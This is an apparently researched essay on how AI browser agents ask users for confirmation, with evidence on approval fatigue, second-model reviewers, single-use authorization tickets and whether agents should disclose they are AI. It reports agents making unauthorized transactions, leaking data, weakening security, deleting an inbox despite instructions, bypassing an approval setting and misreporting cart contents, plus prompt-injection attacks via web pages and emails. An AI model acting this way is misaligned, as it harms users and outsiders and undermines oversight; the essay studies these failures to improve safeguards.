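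OpenAI's definition of sensitive data includes contact information, so, read strictly, it would require Maya's agent to get her approval before typing her email address into a form on her airline's site. The airline already has that address, so the prompt would protect almost nothing. But OpenAI also lets an agent group well-defined steps that are about to happen, so one prompt could cover both her details and the claim. Google's rule on web forms also requires a prompt here. Maya would probably see one confirmation for a claim she has already authorized, which is acceptable if the prompt shows which flight the claim covers and what happens to her return ticket.

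### Who decides that a rule applies

A confirmation rule can fail because the agent doesn't notice that it applies. Google uses fixed checks for some actions and relies on the model's judgment for others. When Google introduced Chrome's protections, software compared each address with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asked the user before the agent could open one, according to 9to5Google. For payments and messages, Google promised only that the agent would "try to pause". The list works even if the model misunderstands what it is doing, but it doesn't cover risky buttons on unlisted sites.

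Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes a similar check on individual actions. The model proposes a click or keystroke, and a safety system can mark it as allowed, blocked or needing confirmation. The *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) already noted that Google's terms prohibited developers from bypassing a required confirmation.

OpenAI tells developers to enforce confirmations in their own software and not rely only on instructions to the model. If the model proposes several actions at once, the software should stop before the first one that needs approval. If the model writes a script, a single approval to run it could cover dozens of actions, so the check has to be inside the functions that the script calls. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, the check is so narrow that an agent creating a visitor badge for someone called Mira can type only "Mira" in the name box and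 click only the button that creates the badge. This works because the programmer knows the whole task in advance, and it would be much harder to write an equivalent check for every airline's refund page.

Users can adjust some of these checks. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, they may be able to let ChatGPT read from connected apps, or take low-risk actions in them, without asking. OpenAI says that in the cloud browser, permission to visit a site doesn't count as approval for a booking or payment there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* also describes a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise on certain sites. Supervising is demanding, but it may suit a bank's site, where many small steps could matter and no single prompt would cover the risk.

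Anthropic offers three approval modes for Claude. In manual mode, Claude generally asks before each action, though in the older side panel the user can approve a plan at the start. In automatic mode, the default in the newer side panel, Claude checks each action for signs of data theft or prompt injection. If it blocks an action, it looks for a safer one or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about every step. The third mode skips approvals. Anthropic writes that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but also that some actions need explicit permission in every mode. It's unclear how both can be true, unless the user gives that permission in the original request. Anyone considering this mode for a bank account would need to know which statement is correct.

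### Does a written confirmation policy help?

OpenAI tested its models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written rules for when an agent must pause and get approval. The tests used the difficult simulated office tasks in which GPT-5.6 Sol made so many unauthorized transactions. The models worked in email, messaging, project management and sales applications, and every task could be completed safely. The policy, which OpenAI gives the model by default in its products, requires approval for actions such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. OpenAI reports how often each kind of harmful outcome occurred.

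| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
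| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The one-page policy prevented about four-fifths of Sol's unauthorized transactions and more than half of its misaligned outcomes overall. With the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions about as often (7.4%) as Astra, a newer and better-trained model, did without one (6.8%).

Astra gained much less, with its overall rate falling only from 3.4% to 3.0%. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these figures, so the difference could be chance. The most likely reason for the small gain is that Astra was already pausing in most of the cases the policy covers. OpenAI trained it to take care with consequential actions and to follow confirmation policies, and practice with written policies may have taught it when to pause even without one. Comparing the columns therefore doesn't fully separate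 the effect of judgment from the effect of rules.

The policy didn't reduce data exfiltration by Astra, meaning disclosure to people who shouldn't have the data. The rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it, a difference that is probably noise. This may be because a leak is harder to recognize than a payment, which usually has a button and an amount. An agent can leak data while doing ordinary work, for instance by attaching a spreadsheet with a second sheet it hasn't read, or by sharing a folder with the wrong Alex. A rule that requires approval before sharing sensitive data doesn't help if the agent doesn't realize the data is sensitive or the recipient is wrong. If this is right, more rules about when to ask would help Astra little, and checking what is in a file and who will receive it would help more.

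Judgment still matters when both models have a policy, since Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes was less than half of Sol's. But Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of runs on these difficult tasks, which is a good reason to enforce the most important confirmations in software.

These figures also leave out one side of the formula, because they measure harm and OpenAI doesn't report alongside them how many unnecessary questions the models asked. A model that asked before every click could score very well and be useless to Maya. We would need both numbers to judge a policy.

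OpenAI wrote a separate policy for dots, its always-on agents, and gave it higher priority among the agent's instructions than the corresponding policy has in Codex, its coding product. On a harder selection of the office tasks, dots had a severe misalignment rate of 0.84%, slightly lower than the same model's rate in Codex. The policy, its priority and the surrounding software all differed, so the lower rate can't be attributed to the policy alone.

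OpenAI's human testers also attacked the dots and found weaknesses in how they handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. Changes to the policy fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. If Maya writes "don't bother me with questions", she wants fewer interruptions, but she hasn't agreed to let anyone who emails her have her passport number. The agent should ask her fewer questions but still check before the most serious actions, and if it can't ask, it should leave those actions undone.

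Auto-review, OpenAI's second model for checking risky commands, can do some of this work without interrupting anyone. OpenAI tested the version it uses for dots with 30 edited examples in each of six categories, including financial commitments, data disclosure and unauthorized messages. It caught disallowed actions fairly well, but was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action. This is to be expected, because a reviewer can detect that a payment doesn't match Maya's request, but only Maya can decide whether to allow a payment that her request leaves unclear.

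### When the user can't answer

Suppose Maya paid $400 for her ticket. In the live chat, the airline offers $250 as a final settlement, and the offer expires in ten minutes. The agent messages her but gets no reply because she is on another flight with her phone off.

None of the three companies' rules appears to let the agent accept a settlement on its own. OpenAI's cloud browser requires confirmation for financial or legal commitments, which would include a settlement. Google may hand control back to the user when a site asks the user to accept its terms. Anthropic prohibits financial transactions, and giving up $150 in exchange for a quick payment looks like one. These products can work while the user is away, but they stop when they need the user. ChatGPT's cloud browser pauses until the user confirms, and Google's Spark, when using a remote browser, stops at steps such as signing in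 until the user takes over.

The agent has some good reasons to accept the offer. Pausing normally leaves things as they are, but here it would mean turning down the offer, which expires before Maya lands. If the airline is close to bankruptcy, $250 now might be the most she will get. On money alone, she does better by waiting only if the chance of getting the full $400 later is above 62.5% ($250 divided by $400). An agent that estimated the chance at 30% could reasonably predict that she would take the offer.

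Even so, the agent should let the offer expire. Maya asked for a refund. A settlement that gives up part of the fare is a different outcome, like the voucher, and her silence doesn't authorize it. The agent may also misjudge her chances, since much of what it knows comes from the airline, which gains if she settles. If agents gave in to deadlines whenever their users were away, companies would have a good reason to set short deadlines and send offers at three in the morning.

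Google's *Computer use* advises developers not to use its tool for actions "where serious errors cannot be corrected". That advice is too strict for a refund, but it fits the settlement, because Maya probably can't pursue the full fare if the agent wrongly accepts the offer. She can still pursue it if the agent wrongly lets the offer lapse.

In the ten minutes it has, the agent should try to contact Maya through any other channel she has set up, with a message she can answer in one word: "The airline offers $250 of your $400 as a final settlement, until 3:40. Accept? If I don't hear from you, I'll let it expire and keep claiming the full amount." It can read the terms to check whether accepting ends the claim. It can also ask the airline to extend the deadline or put the offer in writing, without hinting that she is likely to accept. It should save a copy of the offer for her to use later.

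An automatic reply from the user's mailbox does not count as confirmation. OpenAI reports that when Astra went ahead on automated replies alone in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, its reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognized them as automated. Dots did better in a test of pressure from outsiders. OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 were attacks meant to make them disclose information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded, and in the runs that OpenAI inspected, the dots commonly held back from the risky action and alerted the user.

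The answer would be different if the ten minutes were the time left to file the claim itself. The agent should then submit it, because Maya asked for the claim, she can withdraw it later, and missing the deadline could cost her the full $400. A product that requires confirmation for every web form would let the deadline pass, which is a serious drawback when the user has plainly requested the action. When the user is out of reach, the agent should prefer authorized steps that keep her options open and avoid steps that close them, regardless of which is the default.

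The agent could have avoided much of this trouble by asking a question at the start. It could have foreseen that the airline might offer less than the full fare and that Maya would soon be in the air, so it could have asked, "If they offer less, what's the lowest amount I should accept?" If she had answered "$300", the agent could have turned down $250 without waiting for her. If she had answered "$200", it would have had her permission to accept the offer, as long as the product allowed it and the settlement had no other conditions. OpenAI's advice not to ask early is still sound for approvals, because the agent can't yet describe the action.

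## What makes a confirmation a real decision by the user?

Maya's agent has filled in an airline's refund form and asks her to approve it before submitting it. She taps "Approve" on her phone while looking for her gate. She has made a real decision only if she understood what she was approving and the airline receives that same claim.

### From the filled-in form to the receipt

A confirmation can fail at any stage, starting with preparation, when the agent fills in the form and should stop before pressing "Submit". If the pause depends only on an instruction to the model, the agent may not stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The pause can also come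 too late, after the agent has typed sensitive details into the page.

The system then has to describe what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and 31 involved approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. A person who approves "python3 setup.py" authorizes whatever code that script contains, which the prompt doesn't show. Similarly, a request to approve "click Continue" wouldn't show Maya what the click would do.

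Sometimes the user sees no confirmation prompt. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They had set one of Claude's permissions to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking and marked the request as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their instructions. A draft does little harm, and the inference may well have been right, but people choose "Needs approval" because they want Claude to ask, and the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked".

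If Maya does get a prompt, she has to read it and decide. She may approve out of habit or without knowing the answer.

The approved action then has to run as described. Maya might take ten minutes to reply, and by then the airline's page may have reloaded with the voucher option selected. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that weaknesses in approval software have also let actions through without the user's approval.

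Finally, the system should keep a record, and the agent's own log isn't reliable enough to serve as one. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, a browser agent. When one participant added two side dishes to a pizza order, the log reported three items in the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart held only two. Maya's record should therefore contain the airline's claim number and a copy of the page that displayed it, which would be better evidence than the agent's message "I've submitted it" if the airline later denies receiving the claim.

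### A poor prompt and a better one

A poor prompt for Maya's refund might look like this:

> Your refund is ready. Continue? Yes / No

Some products' prompts have been even less specific. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of Manus, another agent, among the products that ask "Allow this action?" with no context. Maya could answer "Yes" to either prompt and end up with a voucher, a refund for the wrong flight or a cancelled return trip.

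A better prompt would give her the details:

> Submit this refund claim to the airline?
>
> - Claim: full refund for your seat on Tuesday's cancelled flight
> - Amount: $400, to the Visa card ending in 4417 that you paid with
> - Account: your account on the airline's website
> - Unchanged: your return flight on Sunday, and your friend's ticket
> - Can't be undone: once the airline pays, you can't switch to a free seat on a later flight
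> - Assumption: you haven't already agreed to take another flight
>
> Submit claim / Edit / Don't submit
>
> If you don't answer, I'll wait. The airline accepts claims until Friday.

Each line lets Maya catch a different mistake, and she can read the whole prompt in perhaps twenty seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends an edit button and a clear statement of what happens if nobody responds. It suggests marking actions green, yellow or red by how easily the user can undo them. A red mark would warn Maya to be careful, but she needs the sentence about the later flight to know what she would lose.

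A confirmation should take the amount, card and recipient from the form the browser is about to send, and the website's name from the browser itself, because an agent that has misunderstood the action will repeat the mistake in its summary. Suppose a page has persuaded the agent that an outside claims company needs access to Maya's mailbox. The agent might ask her to approve "the next refund step", much as the agents in Hossen's experiments recommended the attacker's application to their users. Software that read the consent screen directly would ask her whether to give that company access to all her mail.

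The form won't contain everything, though. It may show the amount and the card, while the effect on the return flight appears only in the airline's terms. The agent may misread those terms, so the confirmation prompt should mark anything drawn from them as the agent's interpretation and link to the relevant passage.

Evidence is mixed on whether listing the agent's assumptions helps users. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants, who were checking the agent's answers to questions, found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. The study was small and participants weren't approving live actions, but it suggests that such a list can reassure people without making them more careful. The prompt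 should therefore include only assumptions that Maya can check from what she knows, such as whether she has accepted another flight.

### Approval for one action only

Maya's approval should cover only the $400 claim she saw. In their October 2026 work on authorization across interfaces, Zhu and Wang propose enforcing this with a single-use ticket.

Before an action runs, the software works out what the action would do, checks that against a policy and reads the current state of the account or file. It then issues a ticket that covers only that action by that route, such as a particular web form. Just before the action takes effect, the software checks again, and if anything relevant has changed, the ticket is void. The software counts the action as done only when the system that performed it returns a matching receipt.

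Zhu and Wang's tickets come from an automated policy check, but software could tie Maya's approval to an action in the same way. If the form switched from cash to a voucher after she approved it, her ticket would no longer match the form and the agent would have to ask again. The agent couldn't use the ticket in the airline's live chat either, because chat is a different route. And if the page froze after the agent pressed "Submit", it couldn't use the ticket to file a second claim.

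Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios on each of two test systems. Across both systems, 960 actions went ahead, 2,312 were refused, and 192 went ahead after the software prepared them again. An independent checker accepted every run. This is good evidence that the design works when someone has listed every route by which an action can happen. Here the list had 60 routes across five kinds of interface. Nobody has made such a list for Maya's airline, and the airline would have to supply the receipts.

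Signed payment mandates use a similar idea for purchases. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, first published in September 2025, a shopper approves a record of the items and the price, and the shopper's device signs it with a cryptographic key. If Maya approved a replacement seat at $180 and the shop then charged $210, the charge wouldn't match the signed record. For purchases the agent makes while she is away, she can sign limits in advance, such as a maximum price.

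A signature shows that Maya's device approved those details, but a careless tap produces the same signature as a careful one. The signature could even hurt her in a dispute, since the bank could use it as proof that she authorized a payment whose details she never read.

### How carefully people read prompts

Security researchers worried about inattentive approval long before AI agents existed. They use the term "habituation" for people's tendency to stop noticing a warning they see repeatedly. Yan cites a 2012 study of Android permissions as evidence that people may overlook or misunderstand what an app asks for. Yan also cites a 2008 study of how long it would take people to read the privacy policies they encounter. Michael and Roesner cite later work on "privacy fatigue" suggesting that people who feel overwhelmed by prompts often grant more access than they should.

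The largest recent measurements come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test whether people would notice a bad command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and included a clearly dangerous command in one prompt partway through each session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

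The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The result is still alarming. By the earlier estimate, a prompt for the $40 hotel room is worth the interruption only if Maya catches at least 42% of errors, and she wouldn't if she were as inattentive as the testers.

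Many people avoid confirmation prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off, according to Anthropic, and 62% of users have at some point used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which lets it do almost anything. Of the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved automatic approval.

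People outside the software industry did better in Yan's study, conducted in August 2026. Its 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from the coding study. The participants also had no real money or private data at stake.

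The 40% they let through weren't all mistakes, either. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. A user who understands and accepts an offer to do something extra has authorized it. It is more worrying that 12 of the 34 let the assistant read recent bank transactions, which the task didn't require.

A long run of approvals is weak evidence of what a person wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. If Maya has approved twenty prompts in a row, the agent shouldn't conclude that she would approve the next one.

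### Alternatives to asking every time

Developers have several ways to reduce the number of prompts.

| Approach | What the user gains | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts | More attention for each one | A chance to catch mistakes in the other steps |
| Approving a plan in advance | A say in the approach before work begins | Sight of details that don't exist yet, such as the final amount |
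| Batching several actions | One interruption instead of many | Attention to each item, so a bad one can slip through |
| Drafts | The chance to read and edit exactly what will go out | Time, because the user has to finish the job |
| A delay with undo | No interruption when all is well | Protection if nobody is watching or the action is irreversible |
| Standing permission by site or amount | No repeated questions about routine actions | Control over future cases that the rule happens to cover |
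| Review by a second model | A reviewer that doesn't tire | The user's knowledge of what they want |

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission requests. This may be partly because plans more often need changing, but plans also cover choices people have opinions about. Maya cares whether the agent will accept a voucher, though she may not care which menu it opens. She still needs to confirm the claim itself, because she can't tell from a plan to "request a refund" that the form covers both flights.

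Batching works best for similar actions that the user can compare at a glance. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) contrasts A2A, a protocol for passing work between agents, with another, CORAL. A2A requires consent for every transaction, which can lead users to approve mechanically, while CORAL combines consent requests. Maya could reasonably approve three receipts for one expense claim together. If the batch also included a payment to someone new, she might miss it, so the agent should ask about that payment separately.

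Drafts work well for messages. If the agent writes a complaint to the airline and Maya reads it before pressing "Send", she sees the exact words the airline will see rather than a summary. Drafts are less useful for a form that the site discards when the session expires.

Yan proposed a short countdown for reversible actions but didn't test it. The agent would announce the action and carry it out unless the user cancelled. Email would suit this because the software can hold a message for a minute before sending it. Since silence doesn't authorize anything new, a countdown suits only steps that Maya has already authorized, such as sending the airline a booking reference.

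Yan found that standing permissions, which let people decide once in advance, protected them less than approving each action separately. In the study, 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task, about 20 percentage points less than people who were asked to approve each action.

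Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the prompt. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them. These participants felt as much in control as the other groups did. Yan's study can't show why this group approved more, because the three groups' systems differed in several ways and these participants saw only the prompts that their own rules produced.

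The categories were probably too broad. Neither "allow" nor "never" for all spending suits someone who wants to buy a train ticket but not a lounge pass. Maya could instead let the agent spend up to $20 a day on one travel site. The limit should apply to the day's total, because a limit of $20 per purchase would permit fifty purchases of $19. Broad rules can still work where the user's answer is the same every time. In Yan's simulated day, a "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no useful ones, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

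### Review by a second model

Coding agents increasingly send risky actions to another model for review instead of asking the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how this reduces interruptions with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where the agent can work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it stopped to ask the user only three times. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions by an overeager agent.

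Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment where human testers caught 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the rate only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the model missed. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the model would have blocked in the same experiment, so the comparison covers only missed dangerous commands.

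Those commands were dangerous no matter who asked for them. OpenAI's reviewer for dots did somewhat worse when the user's authorization was unclear.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, show how serious this weakness can be. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as deleting old files and restarting services, and recorded what each product's automatic reviewer approved. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of work tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user didn't state this limit in the request. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the reviewer approved.

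Across the tasks, the reviewers let through 54% of such out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions. Stronger reviewing models didn't consistently help. One missed far fewer of these actions, but only because it returned no verdict in the cases that were supposed to get its most careful reasoning, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a refusal.

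Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agents had read. Like the reviewers, a stranger would have missed many of them, but the user would have known whose files were whose. When Yang and colleagues added the missing limits to the requests, the reviewers' miss rates on those 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents had the limits from the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

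The few extra words that would guide Maya's agent would therefore also help a reviewer. If she added "only my ticket", the reviewer could catch a claim that included her friend, which it would otherwise have no reason to question. If she doesn't, the agent can ask her at the start, when she is most likely to be paying attention.

The developer of a browser agent also has to decide which actions the second model should review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* evaluates an action only when the agent requests permission to cross a boundary. A coding agent's sandbox provides that boundary, and most of the work stays inside it. Maya's airline account has no such boundary, because every click reaches the live site. The developer therefore has to make sure the click that submits the claim goes to the reviewer.

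## What does the agent owe people who think they are dealing with the user?

Maya has approved a claim for her agent to submit, but the airline employee in the live chat still assumes that she is typing. The agent could correct this in one sentence, but whether it should do so depends on what the mistake changes.

### What each recipient believes

A mistaken belief about who filled in a routine form is unlikely to cause harm. Whoever processes Maya's refund form probably assumes that she filled it in, perhaps with help. The airline owes her the same amount either way, because her claim rests on the airline's own booking record. The assumption matters if the form asks who is completing it or includes a declaration that the passenger has to make personally.

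When Maya writes a message herself, or reads and approves the agent's draft, the recipient correctly takes it as a statement of what she thinks. The recipient may also assume that she chose the words, which hardly matters in a complaint to an airline but can matter in a condolence, where people treat effort as a sign of feeling. In February 2023, administrators at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed students about a mass shooting at another university, with a note crediting ChatGPT. Students were angry and the college apologized, even though its own staff had signed the message.

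The agent might also send a message Maya never sees. Suppose she has told it to sort out the trip while she is in the air, and it emails the friend on her booking to ask whether the friend wants a refund too. The friend will assume Maya wrote the email and is waiting for the answer, so the reply might include something meant only for her. OpenAI's rule that users approve messages sent in their name would normally prevent this, but a standing permission to send email could allow it.

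In a live conversation, the other person believes much more. The airline's employee thinks Maya is present, remembers what happened at the airport and can make decisions on the spot. The employee may accept the agent's "yes" as identification, treat the agent's guess about Maya's evening as a first-hand account, or make an offer that expires in ten minutes. They may also apologize to her, or skip a break because a stranded passenger seems to be waiting.

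### How people react to an AI

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI can change how they behave. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers weren't told about the chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they were told before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew were curt, and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

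Disclosure can also make people value a message less. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation and then read a reply. AI-written replies made them feel more heard than human-written ones, but they felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

Suspecting someone of using AI to write their messages also lowers people's opinion of them, even when the suspicion is wrong. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 219 pairs of people discussed a policy question by text. Some participants could send replies suggested by an algorithm, and about one message in seven was a suggested reply. Using the suggestions improved people's opinions of each other, but participants thought less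 of a partner they suspected of using them.

People who suspect that an AI wrote a text are poor at telling whether they are right. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), 4,600 participants across six experiments judged whether a person or an AI had written personal profiles for jobs, lodging and dating. They were right 50–52% of the time, hardly better than chance. They relied on misleading clues, such as assuming that a text about family came from a person.

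Not disclosing the use of AI is also risky for the sender. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less than people who didn't. But people whose use of AI was revealed by someone else were trusted even less.

None of these experiments involved an employee deciding a customer's refund. An employee who applies a fixed rule has less freedom than a shopper, so disclosure would probably hurt Maya less than it hurt the sellers. Disclosure could still matter if the employee can choose to waive a fee or make a better offer.

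The 80% fall in sales could support either side of the argument over disclosure. People who would have acted differently if they had known have a good claim that someone should have told them. But the customers who were told were reacting partly to a prejudice, since the undisclosed chatbot had served people as well as a proficient worker. A seller might reasonably ask why it should have to invite that reaction. Still, people are generally free to choose whom they deal with, even for poor reasons, and secrecy takes that choice away from them.

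### When should the agent disclose itself?

Some people would treat the agent as a tool and the message as the user's, with good reason. Executives have long had assistants write letters and email in their name, and few recipients feel cheated when they find out. The recipient mainly needs someone to take responsibility for the message, and Maya does. The Ninth Circuit used similar reasoning about access to websites when it treated Perplexity's agent as the customer's tool. This view also protects the user's privacy. Someone with dyslexia may rely on an agent for all correspondence and not want to explain that to a landlord.

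The comparison with human assistants is less helpful in a live conversation. An assistant who phones the airline normally says "I'm calling for Maya" and doesn't imitate her. Even in letters, people traditionally wrote "p.p." beside a signature to show that they had signed for someone else. A human assistant also knows the employer well and can be embarrassed by a false statement. If the agent invents a detail in a chat that Maya isn't watching, she can't really vouch for it because she doesn't know about it.

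Others think the agent should disclose itself in any conversation. In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings and sounded human, even saying "um". Critics objected that the employees who answered didn't know they were talking to a machine, and Google said it would build in disclosure. The best argument for a general rule is that people won't ask whether they're talking to a machine if they don't suspect it, and when they guess, they do little better than chance. The rule is also easy to follow, because the agent doesn't have to work out what matters to a stranger.

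But it isn't always clear when an exchange becomes a conversation. An email about a booking reference is close to a form, but after five emails in ten minutes the exchange is more like a chat. If every trivial message carried a label, people might stop reading the labels, as they do with other repeated warnings. An airline could also treat the disclosure as a reason to end the chat, leaving Maya with a slower way to get her money.

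A narrower rule would require the agent to disclose that it is an AI only when someone sincerely asks or when knowing would matter to that person. Maya's agent could then request a receipt without a label, but it would still have to tell a friend who was about to confide in her. The agent would have to judge what matters to someone it knows little about, while pursuing a task that may go better if it says nothing.

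The narrower rule works well for written messages, and the conversational rule works well for live chats. Maya's agent doesn't need to label a form or a message she has approved. If it writes to her friend without her seeing the message, it should identify itself, because otherwise the friend will think Maya is asking. In a live chat, it should identify itself in its first message. Reading one sentence takes the employee almost no time, and the agent needn't explain why Maya uses it. In every case, it should answer a sincere question truthfully.

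### The developers' rules on honesty

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to avoid even the white lies that many people consider harmless. The company's reason, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems say, "both about themselves and about the world".

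Under the constitution, Claude should also "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", according to Mowshowitz in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. The airline's employee isn't a user in this sense, since Maya is the one giving Claude its task. But Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests, and says a good professional doesn't deceive outsiders for a client. Together, these rules forbid Claude from telling the employee that it is Maya, even if she asks it to.

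It is less clear whether Claude has to identify itself before anyone asks. The same passage that Mowshowitz quotes includes the instruction to "never deceive the human into thinking they're talking with a person". Claude could deceive the airline's employee in this way without writing anything false, because the chat window puts Maya's name beside each message. Anthropic could argue that the airline's software creates the impression, not Claude, but Claude knows what the employee will think. Writing "I was so upset when they cancelled" would also strengthen the employee's belief that Maya is writing.

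OpenAI's rules were more flexible in the edition of its Model Spec that it replaced in October 2026. That edition (OpenAI, 2025) barred a model from denying that it was an AI when a user asked directly, unless the developer had explicitly told it to deny this. The model was also supposed to volunteer that it was an AI when there was uncertainty. These rules protected the user, and a developer could give the model a persona with a different name. A shop that calls its chatbot "Sam" isn't impersonating anyone, because no real Sam is supposed to be answering, but an agent that tells an airline "I'm Maya" is using the identity of a real customer whose word the airline relies on.

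That edition did give outsiders some protection. OpenAI allowed its models to engage in high-risk activities, including deception, hacking and acquiring resources, only with explicit authorization. It also asked them to prefer methods that cause little disruption to people other than the user. If a user was having difficulties with a colleague, a model could suggest what to say but should never contact the colleague on its own initiative. The exception for explicit authorization weakens this protection, because a user might think that "just tell them you're me" counts as authorization. Maya can decide what to say about herself, but she can't waive the employee's interest in the truth.

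The current edition describes honesty more broadly. Newsroom America reports that models should be truthful about what they know, what they do, and what they are uncertain of. Acting with care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms. In a customer-service chat, those norms would support saying who is speaking. They are less helpful when an agent emails the user's friend, because norms for that situation are still forming.

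### When the agent is hidden

Agency law has long dealt with people who conceal whom they work for. A developer who wants to buy several adjoining houses cheaply might send someone who appears to be buying for himself. The Restatement calls the developer an "undisclosed principal". The seller can generally hold both the developer and the buyer to the contract. But the seller can cancel if the buyer falsely denies acting for anyone and either of them has reason to know that the seller would refuse to deal with the developer.

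In Maya's chat, the airline knows who the principal is but not that an agent is acting for her. This usually does the airline less harm, because Maya is the customer it expected to hold to any agreement. But if the agent answers "yes, this is Maya" and the airline has a policy against negotiating with AI agents, the airline could argue that the exception for false denials should let it cancel a settlement reached in the chat. A court would have to extend the exception to agree, since it concerns hidden principals, but the false answer would still put Maya's refund at needless risk.

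Apparent authority is also awkward to apply to a hidden agent. It depends on what an outsider reasonably infers from the user's own conduct, and an airline employee who thinks Maya is typing has no belief about an agent's authority. If the agent accepts a voucher without her authorization, the airline can argue more simply that Maya used software and the software accepted the voucher.

US law on electronic contracts gives that argument some support. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, an automated program can form a contract with a person. The airline might also rely on estoppel, a rule that can hold Maya responsible if she carelessly led the employee to believe something and the airline suffered by relying on it. If she objects an hour later, before she has used the voucher, the airline has probably lost very little. Her agent should therefore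 report a mistaken acceptance at once.

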